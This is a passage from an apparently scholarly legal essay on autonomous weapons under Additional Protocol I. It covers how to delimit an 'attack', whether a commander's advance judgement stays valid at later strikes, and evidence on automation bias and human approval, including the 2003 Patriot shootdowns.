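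The definition also wrongly favours commanders who exercise less control. If a commander renews her order every two hours, she makes three attacks in six hours and must justify the expected civilian harm of each by the advantage of that attack alone. If she gives a single order for the whole six hours and stops supervising, she makes one attack and may weigh the harm at one site against the advantage gained at all of them.

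Even McFarland does not count this way, since he describes activating a weapon as a decision to carry out "one or more" attacks.

A definition of an attack is circular in the same way if the commander can move the attack's boundary by rewording her order. If an attack is "an operation in a bounded time and place" and she chooses the bounds, she can choose 400 square kilometres and six hours, so someone else has to set the bounds.

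### Separate objectives in a town

Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I might supply a boundary. It classes a bombardment as indiscriminate if it treats several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives as one when they are in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians. Its drafters had in mind area bombing, in which an air force drew a line around a town's barracks, factories and railway yards and bombed everything inside it. An officer who called a town's radars one "network" and bombed the town as a single target would break this rule.

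The text does not support the conclusion that separate objectives must mean separate attacks. The rule concerns how the attacker aims and does not limit how many objectives one attack may cover. It forbids one kind of attack on several objectives, so the drafters evidently thought that a single attack could have several. An aircraft that aims each missile at a particular radar complies with the rule, even in a town, and the rule does not apply to two radars on empty hillsides.

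Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac ask whether the rule prevents an autonomous weapon from attacking several distinct targets in one mission without authorisation from its user, or permits this as long as the targets belong to a larger, coherent military objective. They leave the question open. Neither reading seems right. The first adds an authorisation requirement that is not in the text, and the second would let a planner treat separate objectives in a town as one, which the rule forbids. The rule does limit what an officer can count as one objective, but only in populated places, where she can't treat two distinct radars as one by calling them a network.

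### The attack "as a whole"

When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the military advantage expected from an attack means the advantage from "the attack considered as a whole and not only from isolated or particular parts". Germany, Italy and several other states made similar declarations.

The declarations sensibly allow a commander to count what a strike contributes to the whole attack. Suppose bombers can get through only if two radars are both out of action. Destroying the first radar achieves almost nothing by itself, so a commander who could count only the immediate effect of that strike would undervalue it.

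A government might cite these declarations to argue that the flight was one attack, but they would not prove its case. They confirm that an attack can have parts and explain how to value those parts once someone has established what the attack is. Two strikes half an hour apart, both meant to open a path for the same bombers, could well be parts of one attack, but the wording doesn't help decide whether two strikes a day apart are. The declarations also don't remove the duty to take feasible precautions at each site. They record how particular states understand the treaty and don't bind other states.

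The declarations do, however, show that an air force may have an honest reason, unrelated to escaping human judgement, for treating many strikes as one attack. If the strikes are separate attacks, a critic could insist that the commander justify each one by what it achieves alone.

### When a mine becomes an attack

A mine may explode months after the last human act, which raises the question of when the attack begins. The ICRC's commentary on the protocols (Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann, 1987) reports a "general feeling", during an earlier enquiry, that there is an attack "whenever a person is directly endangered by a mine laid". The passage is quoted by the Case Matrix Network, which compiles legal sources on war crimes. The commentary is a scholarly work, written mostly by people who had served in the ICRC's delegation at the conference that adopted the protocols, so it carries weight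 as an informed reading. But it is not law, and here it only reports what most participants felt.

On this reading, a soldier who buries a mine in an empty field has not yet attacked anyone. The attack occurs when somebody is in direct danger, which may be long after the soldier has left. This delay is a problem for anyone who counts attacks by human decisions. The word "whenever" also suggests that one minefield can produce several attacks, though the participants were discussing whether a laid mine is an attack, not how to count attacks.

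Whether the aircraft makes one attack or two then depends on what counts as direct danger. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac set out three possible moments when direct danger from an autonomous weapon could begin: when it selects an object to strike, when it identifies the object as a potential target, or when someone activates it and it starts comparing what it detects with its target profiles. If danger begins at activation, everything in the search area is in danger from the start, so the aircraft could begin a single attack on both radars at 06:00. If danger begins at either of the other moments, the aircraft does not begin to attack the second radar until it has found that radar. The attack might end when the weapon shuts down, runs out of munitions or stops searching.

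They also consider looking for the human act that triggers an attack. The CCW's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996) partly supports this approach, though it does not cover anti-ship mines at sea. Where Additional Protocol I bans indiscriminate attacks, the mines protocol bans indiscriminate use, which it defines by how forces place the mines. For the aircraft, the nearest equivalent to placing a mine is activation. But treating activation as the trigger brings back the rule that one decision counts as one attack, and the negotiators may have written "use" instead of "attack" only to avoid the problem. In 2019 the United States told the other CCW states that merely activating a weapon "might not constitute an 'attack' at all".

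The duty to suspend an unlawful attack is another possible basis for treating the whole morning as one attack, but calling the 30 minutes between the two radars a suspension would be a strained reading. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac point out that a new attack presumably needs new legal assessments, whereas a suspended one that resumes may not. Under Article 57, however, the duty to suspend applies when an attacker discovers something wrong with "the objective" or with the harm that attacking it would do. At 06:40 the aircraft had not yet found the second radar, so it had no attack on that radar to suspend.

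### What the Ntaganda judges disagreed about

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has argued over the meaning of "attack" more openly than any other court. Bosco Ntaganda commanded rebels in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the court's appeals chamber confirmed his 30-year sentence in March 2021. One charge against him was intentionally directing attacks against protected buildings. According to the Lieber Institute's *Ntaganda Appeals Chamber Judgment Divided on Meaning of “Attack”*, his fighters had dug trenches around a church at Sayo and lit a fire inside to cook. The trial judges held that this was not an "attack" because it happened some time after the assault, not during the fighting. A separate opinion published by the ICC describes a further ruling that looting medical equipment from the hospital at Mongbwalu was not an attack either, because it was not an act of violence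 against the adversary.

The prosecutor appealed on two grounds, both about the meaning of "attack" (ICC summary, 2021). According to the Lieber Institute's *Symposium Intro*, she argued that the provision covers violence against cultural objects whether or not fighting is under way.

The prosecutor lost her appeal, but the five judges were divided. Judges Morrison and Hofmański gave reasons for rejecting it. Judge Bossa, who evidently wrote another of the opinions, agreed with Judges Eboe-Osuji and Ibáñez that the trial judges had read "attack" narrowly. But Bossa and Eboe-Osuji would still have acquitted Ntaganda over the hospital.

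None of this helps much with the radars, because the judges were deciding which acts are attacks, not where one attack ends and the next begins. A missile that destroys an enemy radar during a war is an attack on either side's reading. The provision also comes from criminal law on internal conflicts, and the prosecutor herself argued that "attack" meant something different there than elsewhere in the court's statute. The trial judges did treat the lapse of time as a reason to separate the cooking fire from the assault, but they did not say how many hours would be enough.

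According to the Case Matrix Network, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted the ICRC commentary's description of an attack in an older case, *Strugar* (2005). The commentary describes an attack as a combat action, meaning the use of armed force to carry out a military operation. This fits the idea of counting by operation, but it doesn't settle how many attacks an operation contains, because one operation can include many combat actions.

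### Salvoes, swarms, minefields and guns

The law does not set a boundary between one attack and the next, so negotiators drafting a rule would have to choose one, and it should give sensible results in ordinary cases.

Suppose a launcher fires 12 rockets within a minute at an enemy battery of six guns. Counting by use of force gives 12 attacks, and counting by target gives six. Under either count, the officer would have to judge each attack separately, although they all concern one place at one moment. Armies have fired salvoes like this for generations. Counting by military objective gives one attack. Grouping all fire within 1 km and 15 minutes also gives one, if the guns stand close together.

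The wording of the condition has a gap when applied to a *swarm*, a group of drones that coordinate with one another. Suppose an officer launches ten drones at an air-defence battery. Each drone explodes on its target, and they share sensor data so that no two hit the same thing. When one destroys the radar, another that was heading for it turns to a missile launcher 300 m away. That is still the same attack, because the launcher belongs to the same battery. If the drone instead flies 12 km to a different battery, the swarm has begun another attack, even though no single drone has made two. Article 36 wrote that "a machine" may not go from one attack to another without human judgement. Read literally, this would restrict an aircraft with ten missiles but not ten drones that did the same damage. The paper's underlying principle, that people must judge every attack, does cover the swarm, so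 the rule should count the attacks made by the whole group, not by each drone.

Minefields are harder to accommodate. If soldiers mine a track in March and the mines destroy one lorry each in April, May and June, any count based on objectives or time gives three attacks. Nobody judged the June lorry individually, only the class of vehicles that might come along. If the condition requires more than that, it forbids unattended minefields. If a judgement about a class is enough even after three months, it is hard to see why it would not be enough for the aircraft after 70 minutes. A government that wants to keep anti-vehicle mines would do better to exempt them openly, as Directive 3000.09 does, than to count explosions spread over three months as one attack.

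Counting attacks by military objective alone does not work for a ship's gun. Suppose the gun is on automatic and shoots down four missiles within 30 seconds at 10:00, then three more at 11:00. Each missile is a military objective, so a strict count gives seven attacks, and nobody can think separately about each of the first four. With bounds of 1 km and 15 minutes, the time would work but the distance would not, because the missiles may come from opposite directions. If the bounds at sea are the gun's range and 15 minutes, there are two attacks. The crew then has most of an hour between them, which is ample time to check whether a friendly helicopter has taken off or an airliner is approaching, and to decide whether to leave the gun on automatic. Doing this could save lives. If the second wave came four minutes after the first, it would be part of the same attack, and the condition would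 not require a separate judgement about it.

### A boundary with a fixed size

Combining objectives with limits on distance and time handles these cases best. One attack would be all the force directed at one military objective and any others struck within a fixed distance and time of the first strike. With limits of 1 km and 15 minutes for weapons used on land, the four missiles fired at the radars count as two attacks and the rocket salvo counts as one.

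Measuring the bounds from the first strike prevents an aircraft from crossing the whole square in a single attack. If they were measured from the latest strike, the aircraft could destroy one radar, then another 900 m further on ten minutes later, then a third 900 m beyond that, and so on across the square. Small bounds also limit how much a commander can offset harm at one site against advantage at another, though she could still do so for two radars 500 m apart.

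The figures are a matter of choice. One way to choose them is to ask how large an area and how long a period an officer can realistically assess at one time. The answer will vary, and Article 36 acknowledges that a user may understand a large stretch of sea better than a smaller piece of land. Negotiators could set different figures for land, sea and air, but if they let each commander set her own, her order would again define the attack.

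Drafters would also have to decide whether to use the same unit for weighing military advantage. They could keep the two separate, because the per-attack condition would be a new rule and could define "attack" for its own purposes or use another word. A state could then keep measuring advantage over the whole raid, as the declarations allow, while accepting that a person must judge the strike on each radar. This would remove the good-faith reason for defining an attack broadly.

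Under this definition, the strike on the second radar is a new attack. If the commander judged both sites before take-off, it matters whether her judgement about the second is still sound at 07:10.

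## Whether a judgement made in advance still holds at a later attack

Suppose the commander studied photographs of both radar sites at 05:00, judged that she could lawfully strike both, and launched the aircraft at 06:00. By 07:10, when it reaches the second radar, her judgement is more than two hours old. Whether she can still rely on it depends on what has changed since, and on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which lists the precautions an attacker must take.

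States have not said how long before an attack a judgement may be made. According to Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, the chair of the 2020 CCW expert talks recorded only that it had to be made reasonably close in time to the attack to remain valid. In an October 2025 position paper, the ICRC treats context-specific human assessments as required by IHL. The duties in Article 57 apply at different moments, so a commander may be able to complete some before take-off but not others.

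### Verifying the target

Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The treaty's wording suggests that they do this while planning or deciding. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, adds that if time passes before the attack, the attacker must update the information in case the nature of the target has changed. Quéguiner was an ICRC legal adviser writing in his own name, and he takes this point from another scholar, so it is an interpretation of the treaty, not part of its text. The interpretation is sensible, since otherwise a commander could rely on a month-old photograph. But he does not say how much time has to pass, or whether a person must do the updating.

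Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 requires a particular analysis but does not require a human to carry it out, so a machine may do it. The aircraft would then update the commander's information itself when it checked the second radar's signal and surroundings at 07:10. Jensen thinks machines may one day do the whole analysis as well as people or better, but he does not claim that they can already. He also thinks no state may use a weapon until it can apply the rules.

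Jensen also retells a scenario from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot flies to a target that he cannot see because of bad weather. The pilot relies on his aircraft's computers and on a targeting team, including a lawyer, that approved the target before he took off. Jensen is right that such attacks are routine, and they show that attackers often verify a target in advance. But the team in the scenario had verified one particular target, so the scenario gives much more support to a commander who has photographs of both sites than to one who has never heard of the second radar.

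For a commander without photographs, the second radar is what Quéguiner calls an "emerging target", one that appears suddenly and that nobody could plan for. He accepts that attackers must then act quickly on criteria fixed beforehand, as under a standing order, provided that they leave room for practical precautions. Human Rights Watch found that American estimates of civilian harm in Iraq in 2003 worked fairly well for planned targets, but that there was too little time to make them properly for emerging ones. People handled both kinds of target, however, so this is evidence against hurried attacks on unstudied targets, whoever approves them. An officer with 20 seconds to authorise the strike on the second radar would have the same difficulty.

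### Weighing the harm beforehand

An attacker must also refrain from "deciding to launch" an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. She must weigh this before the launch, and some critics of autonomous weapons want it done even earlier. According to Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, these critics think a machine cannot weigh harm against advantage and conclude that the user must do it ahead of the attack. Defenders of standing orders can welcome that conclusion, but the same critics insist that military advantage depends on the circumstances at the time of the attack. If they are right on both points, the commander must either keep the time between the judgement and the attack short or have someone weigh the attack again.

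*AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality* (2023), an article on the ethical principle of proportionality, offers three ways of settling the matter in advance:

- Forces use the weapon only where there are no civilians.
- Commanders make the proportionality judgement for particular strikes beforehand.
- Commanders put a "price tag" on each kind of military hardware, meaning the amount of civilian harm they will accept for destroying it.

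The article argues that these methods would let autonomous weapons do most of the key tasks in conventional warfare. Each method depends on something staying the same, such as the area remaining empty or the site remaining as the commander judged it. The value assigned to a target can go out of date even if nothing moves, because the value of destroying one more radar depends on how many are left.

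### Constant care and the duty to stop

The opening paragraph of Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. Quéguiner points out that "military operations" is broader than "attacks" and includes movements before any fighting. The duty therefore covers the aircraft's 15 km flight from one radar to the next, whether the strikes count as one attack or several. A commander can prepare to meet the duty before take-off but cannot fully discharge it then. Jensen accepts that the duty continues. He quotes a manual he helped to write on the law of cyber operations, which calls for awareness of the situation at all times, not only during preparation.

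The disagreement is about who or what may exercise constant care. Some states and experts infer from this duty that a person must supervise the weapon and be able to intervene, and Norway has also relied on the duty in its arguments. Others reply that the duty requires only what is feasible. Jensen wants users to ensure that the autonomous system itself can exercise constant care, which would be demanding for an aircraft that can take account only of what its sensors detect.

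The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is the hardest to fulfil in advance, because it concerns what people learn after planning the attack. It applies if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the attack would kill too many civilians. Quéguiner reads it as binding everyone involved, including the pilot, and concludes that instructions given before an attack can never be final.

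Quéguiner gives two examples from NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999. In one, a pilot attacking a radar noticed a church nearby after he had released his weapon, and steered the weapon into some woods. In the other, NATO had already made a series of attacks on what it took for a military convoy when its planners began to have doubts. They sent a slower aircraft to look and suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes. When they learned that the convoy included civilian vehicles, they cancelled all further attacks. This is close to a review between successive attacks, and it worked, but too late for anyone already hit. Quéguiner adds that the planners might still be liable for not having doubts sooner.

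Jensen replies that shells and some missiles cannot be called back once fired. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac report that some states make a related point, that ordinary "fire and forget" missiles might be unlawful if the duty to cancel required active supervision. This is a good argument about a missile in flight, but the aircraft at 07:05 is still searching and has fired nothing at the second radar. Jensen himself writes that attackers must keep applying the law until they launch the attack. He also holds that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel an attack, using information from outside or what it has detected itself. So even on his permissive reading, an aircraft that fired regardless of what its camera showed would be unlawful, though he does not require that a person be able to tell it to stop.

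A commander can hardly avoid the duty by choosing not to receive the aircraft's pictures, even though nothing then "becomes apparent" to anybody. Quéguiner describes a similar case, in which a tank driver has orders to shell a bridge and sees that fleeing civilians have taken refuge under it. The driver may not carry on in "wilful blindness", on the assumption that his superiors have taken the civilians into account.

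### What "feasible" allows

When Britain signed the protocol, it understood "feasible" to mean whatever was practicable in all the circumstances at the time, including those relevant to the success of the operation. Quéguiner writes that this seemed to let armies put their military interests first. By the time Britain ratified the protocol, it had added humanitarian considerations to its definition, and the CCW's mines protocol defines the word similarly.

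On Quéguiner's reading, states have no duty to buy the most precise weapons available, but they must use any they own where practically possible. If the same principle applies to information, an air force need not fit its aircraft with a video link, but a commander whose aircraft has one may not leave it off just to save trouble.

The meaning of "at the time" is less clear. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac ask whether it refers to when someone activates the weapon or when the weapon reaches the target area, and they find no settled answer. The later moment makes more sense for a second attack. A precaution that was impossible at 06:00, because nobody knew where the radar was, may be easy at 07:10, when the aircraft has found it and is sending pictures.

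A commander who relies on a standing order also gives up some choices that Article 57 requires an attacker to make. Attackers must aim to minimise civilian harm when they choose their methods, including the hour of attack. In 2003 American forces tried, where possible, to bomb Iraqi cities at night, when people had left the streets. The commander of the radar aircraft chose a six-hour period, but the aircraft fires whenever it finds a radar, even if the market across the road is due to close in 20 minutes.

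It also makes it harder to choose, among targets that offer a similar advantage, the one that endangers civilians least. If the order allows four strikes and the square contains six radars, the aircraft will attack the first four it finds, even if the other two stand in open fields. Jensen thinks an autonomous weapon would have to be capable of making this choice correctly, and that its ability to loiter and gather information could help. To make the choice, the aircraft would have to survey the square before it fired, and the radars might move in the meantime.

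### What can change before the second attack

With a good enough camera, the aircraft could in principle detect some changes at the site by itself, such as a family stopping beside the radar, refugees putting up tents, or the crew walking out with their hands raised. The commander can write a condition that tells the aircraft to hold fire in such cases, but only for changes she foresees. McFarland lists among the risks of automated systems their tendency to fail when they meet problems their developers did not explicitly prepare them for.

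Other changes can't be detected at the site. If the two governments agree a ceasefire from 07:00, the radar looks and sounds the same at 07:10 as it did before. The same is true if the commander's aim changes, for example if at 06:50 she sends her bombers by a northern route, out of the radar's range. Destroying the radar may now achieve very little, so a level of civilian harm that she had accepted an hour earlier could be excessive. Better sensors on the aircraft would not detect either change, so somebody has to be able to contact the aircraft, or the order has to have expired already.

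A ceasefire is therefore a problem for the view that an autonomous weapon could do all of the checking. It is a weaker argument for fresh authorisation, because a commander with a working link can recall the aircraft when she hears of the ceasefire. If the aircraft is out of contact, a short time limit helps protect against attacks after the ceasefire begins.

### Changes that the earlier attacks cause

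The first strikes alter the case for later ones, even if nobody else does anything. Suppose four radars cover the route the bombers will take. With all four working, the enemy would shoot down eight bombers. Destroying the first radar would reduce that to four, the second to two, the third to one and the fourth to none. The aircraft's first strike therefore saves four bombers and its last saves one. If each strike were likely to kill two civilians living nearby, a commander might reasonably find the first proportionate and the last excessive, even though the radars are identical.

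The aircraft would treat the two strikes alike if it relied on a target value fixed before take-off, or on an order to hold fire when the camera shows more than ten people. She could set a stricter condition for later strikes, such as allowing none within 500 m of a house after the third strike, and the aircraft could apply it without a link. But this assumes that the aircraft's count of destroyed radars is right. The aircraft finds radars by their signals, so it cannot distinguish one that has been switched off from one that has been destroyed. Its count would also leave out two others that artillery had already hit.

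The value of a later strike can also rise. If bombers can get through only when two radars are both out of action, destroying the first makes the second a more valuable target. Quéguiner gives the example of an army that wants to stop an enemy advance by destroying every bridge over a river. A pilot may think the harm of destroying each bridge outweighs its value, even though the operation as a whole is proportionate.

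That reasoning depends on the operation succeeding. If civilians are sheltering under one of the bridges and the attackers must leave it standing, the enemy can cross there, and the attackers gain much less from destroying the others. Someone following the operation would see that it was no longer justified, but an aircraft under a standing order would move on to the next bridge on its list.

The enemy also reacts. After the first radar explodes, other crews may switch theirs off, set out decoys as Yugoslav forces did in 1999, or drive into a village. Using civilians as a shield is illegal, but they are still civilians and the attacker must take account of them. Neighbours and ambulance crews may also hurry to the first site, where they could be at risk if the next radar is only a few hundred metres away. A commander can foresee that the enemy will react in some such way, but she is unlikely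 to foresee which village a crew will drive into.

### How quickly a judgement goes out of date

Some rough sums help to show how much a later review could achieve. All the figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose that groups of civilians arrive beside a radar at random, at an average of 0.1 an hour, and that the commander knows the site was empty at 06:00. The chance that at least one group arrives within *t* hours is 1 − e<sup>−0.1*t*</sup>, which is about 11 per cent by 07:10, 18 per cent by 08:00 and 45 per cent by noon. If someone checked the site at 08:00 and 10:00 and never missed anyone, the chance of an unnoticed arrival would stay at or below about 18 per cent until noon.

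The chance that someone is at the site when the missile lands also depends on how long each group stays after arriving. If every group leaves after an hour, the chance settles at about 10 per cent and stays there however long the flight lasts. The commander could have allowed for this passing traffic in her original judgement. If the groups are refugees who make camp and stay, the chance climbs towards 45 per cent. A judgement made in advance therefore holds up better when people come and go at a known rate than when the change is lasting.

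The weapon's errors, by contrast, are assumed to be independent. At the rate of 2 per cent per strike used earlier, 12 strikes carry a 22 per cent chance of at least one error and an expected 0.24 wrongful strikes (12 × 0.02). Reviewing the results after every three strikes does not reduce either figure, because one chance error does not help predict the next. To prevent such errors, a person would have to look at each target before the aircraft fired and see what the aircraft had missed.

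Now suppose instead that there is a 5 per cent chance of a shared fault, such as a target profile that matches only civilian weather radars, which makes every strike wrong. Most missions would then go perfectly. But in the remaining 5 per cent all 12 strikes would be wrongful unless somebody stopped them, so the timing of the review makes a large difference:

| Review of completed strikes | Expected number of wrongful strikes |
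|---|---|
| None | 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 |
| After every three strikes, catching the fault half the time | 0.05 × (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375) ≈ 0.28 |
| After the first three strikes, always catching the fault | 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 |
| After the first strike only, always catching the fault | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 |

Here, one reliable look at what the first missile hit is more useful than several later ones, and asking again before each of the other 11 strikes adds nothing. The figure of 0.28 also assumes that each review has an independent chance of finding the fault. If an officer who misses it in the first set of pictures keeps missing it, the expected number is 0.05 × (3 + 0.5 × 9), or about 0.38. Evidence is needed to establish how often real officers would notice the fault.

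The law gives some support to such reviews. A committee reporting to the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal on the 1999 campaign wrote that a few failures do not prove an attacker's precautions inadequate if those precautions worked in a very high percentage of cases. Quéguiner further concludes that an attacker must adjust its precautions after repeated civilian losses to prevent more. According to Human Rights Watch, the White House made this kind of adjustment when it quietly restricted the use of cluster bombs after one malfunctioned during an attack on an airfield in the Serbian city of Nis. The commander cannot make such adjustments during a flight if she sees its results only after it lands.

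### When the first judgement is enough

On the open sea, far from shipping lanes, civilians might arrive at a rate of 0.001 an hour. The chance of any arriving within six hours is about 0.6 per cent, so checking the area again would hardly ever change the decision. The legal standard also differs at sea, where Article 57 requires only "all reasonable precautions", although Quéguiner thinks that customary law requires more detailed measures.

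A short mission has a similar effect. At the original rate of 0.1 arrivals an hour, the chance that someone has arrived by the end of a ten-minute order is 1.7 per cent. In air defence, where the fighting may be too fast for people to follow, some states argue that automated systems may in some conditions be better able than people to take precautions.

These radars are military by nature, which removes one source of change. The states and experts Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac consulted would probably allow more reliance on technical indicators for such targets. But this does not protect people living next to the radar, or a crew trying to surrender.

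None of these conditions removes a shared fault. If the aircraft makes all 12 strikes within ten minutes, hardly any civilians will have time to arrive, but the expected number of strikes on weather radars is still 0.6. The pictures may not reach the commander until the aircraft has fired its missiles, so she would have to rely on testing before the flight or on an order that made the aircraft wait after its first strike.

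## Whether asking a person again adds real judgement

If the aircraft needs permission before its next strike, an officer has to be available to give or refuse it. During the wait, the enemy may move the radar or jam the link. Asking again benefits the commander only if the officer can catch mistakes that the standing order would not prevent.

The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the CCW expert talks, argues that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgement if she "is only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes it recommends. Article 36 agrees, so both sides accept that a person can give a new order without exercising real judgement. Experiments could help show how often this would happen.

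### How often people give way to a machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by their shape, practised five times, and then judged ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft, with 10 seconds for each picture in the easier rounds and 7 in the harder ones. In most rounds, a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their first answer.

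Participants changed their answer after 23 per cent of the recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a little more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. These figures measure how often people deferred to the advice, which was often right, so they can't be read as error rates.

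In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. These rates include the rounds where the AI was right, about half the total, in which this mistake was impossible. When only the rounds with wrong advice are counted, the rates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

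These figures probably understate how readily participants gave way, because only someone whose first answer is right can be talked out of it. The cadets got 77 per cent of their practice pictures right. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, they gave way in about 10 per cent of the cases in which they were right and the AI was wrong (20 out of roughly 200). The same rough calculation gives about 35 per cent for the public, who got only 52 per cent right in practice. An officer who behaved like the cadets would reject nine out of ten bad targets that she had recognised as bad. Since she would fail to recognise some, she would stop about seven in ten overall, which is far from perfect but much better than approving every attack by reflex.

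There are several reasons to doubt that an officer approving real strikes in a war would do the same. The cadets were looking at drawings for a small course credit. They also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an officer usually sees the machine's proposal first. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training made the cadets more careful but say they cannot prove it. They also did not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning, the mistake a supervisor with a veto is most likely to make.

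The experiments also can't show whether people approve a tenth target more carelessly than the first. The easier rounds always came before the harder ones, so any effect of tiredness can't be separated from the effect of difficulty. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. If the aircraft has correctly identified nine military radars, the officer is therefore likely to look less closely at the tenth target, which may be the weather radar.

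### How much of the outcome depends on the person

An officer who never gives way may still change very little. In Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, two engineers at Tel Aviv University proposed a way to measure a person's share in an outcome. For a weapon that recommends targets and leaves the final decision to a person, the formula is:

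share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the officer's decision to fire or hold fire, and Y is the machine's classification of an object as a target or not. H is *entropy*, a standard measure of uncertainty. H(X) is how uncertain an outsider would be about the officer's decisions, and H(X|Y) is how uncertain the outsider would still be, on average, after learning the machine's classification. The officer's share is 0 if she always follows the machine, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if her decisions are unrelated to its classifications.

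Suppose the machine classifies half of all objects as targets, and the officer follows its advice 95 times out of 100, whatever the advice is. H(X) is then 1 bit. H(X|Y) is −0.05 log<sub>2</sub> 0.05 − 0.95 log<sub>2</sub> 0.95, or about 0.29 bits, so her share is 29 per cent. If she follows the advice 99 times out of 100, her share falls to 8 per cent.

Douer and Meyer then modelled how a perfectly rational officer would behave. The officer and the machine each have some evidence about an object, and each has a *sensitivity*, which measures how well that evidence separates targets from other things. If the officer weighs mistakes the same way as the machine's designers, her share drops below 20 per cent once the machine's sensitivity is more than twice hers, and is close to zero above three times hers. She still decides on every strike, but it would be rational for her to overrule the machine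 only occasionally. Her share is larger if she weighs mistakes very differently from the designers, for instance because she is much less willing to risk hitting civilians.

The model gives the same share to an officer who must approve each strike as to one who can only veto it, because it leaves out time. In practice the difference is large when the officer is too busy to respond, since a strike that needs approval is then held while one that is only subject to veto goes ahead.

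A person's share in the outcome also does not measure their judgement. An officer who tossed a coin would have a share of 100 per cent, while one who studied every site for an hour and found each time that the machine was right would have a share of zero. Everything that goes into the machine's recommendation counts towards the machine's share, including what the commander decided beforehand, such as the rule to hold fire if more than ten people are near the radar. A share near zero therefore suggests that the final approval changes few outcomes, but not that people contributed little to the attack.

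Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students. The students sorted rectangles into two overlapping groups by height while a red or green light showed a computer's classification. For some students, the groups overlapped so much that the better version of the computer was far more accurate than they were. The model predicted a share of 12 per cent for these students, but the measured share was 46 per cent because they trusted themselves too much. If both kinds of mistake count equally, their sensitivity corresponds to about 84 per cent correct answers, whereas copying the light would have given about 87 per cent.

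Students who had an easier version of the task, and could see the difference as well as the computer could, reached the equivalent of about 90 per cent with its help. So a person's second opinion improved the results when she had good evidence of her own, and made them worse when she had poor evidence and overrated it. An officer who can see only the aircraft's label "radar, 96 per cent" is in a worse position than any of these students, because she has no evidence of her own.

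### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries fired on two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US defence secretary. One of the aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* lists both of its crew as dead.

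The air force's inquiry concluded that the Patriot battery had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and had fired under its self-defence rules. The minister told Parliament that the contributing causes included broad criteria for classifying such missiles and the failure of the Tornado's "identification friend or foe" equipment (Hansard, 2004). FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the ministry also considered training and firing doctrine key factors.

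The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had human operators. The Defense Science Board found that the system's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That would have been sensible under a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

If the software had recognised every enemy missile and misclassified only one friendly flight in 4,000, it would have raised about ten false alarms and nine real ones. An operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong about half the time. Someone who knew how crowded the sky was with friendly aircraft had a good reason to doubt an alarm, one that the software's classification alone did not provide. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that friendly fire made up 18 per cent of Patriot's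 engagements, which corresponds to two out of 11.

The board recommended more operator control, along with changes to the software, displays and training that would make this possible. The American delegation's 2018 paper instead stressed operator error, and suggested that better training and adherence to established procedures could prevent accidents of this kind. Adherence would not have saved the Tornado, because the battery was following its rules, and training helps only if it teaches operators when to doubt the system.

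Operators can also doubt the system too much. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

### Disputed approval times in Gaza

Early press reports from the war in Gaza alleged that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide whether to strike targets generated by Lavender, a system that searches databases for suspected combatants. If so, a person formally approved each strike but could hardly have judged it. Kahn and colleagues think this reporting was probably wrong. Drawing on a later *Washington Post* investigation, they suggest that the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted under their rules of engagement.

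The claim appears in a footnote that does not go into the evidence, so it does not settle the matter. But if the claim is right, the important human decision was the threshold that commanders set beforehand, much as they would in a standing order. For example, if they accepted a 90 per cent chance that a target was a combatant, one in ten of the people on the list might have been a civilian, and an approver with no further information could not have identified the civilians, however long she looked.

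### When there are only seconds

The time available for a decision depends on what the weapon is for. The American paper notes that Phalanx, Patriot and the naval system Aegis can hit incoming projectiles much faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. If a second missile is five seconds behind the first, an operator who has to give a new order for it would either approve it by reflex or respond too late to save the ship.

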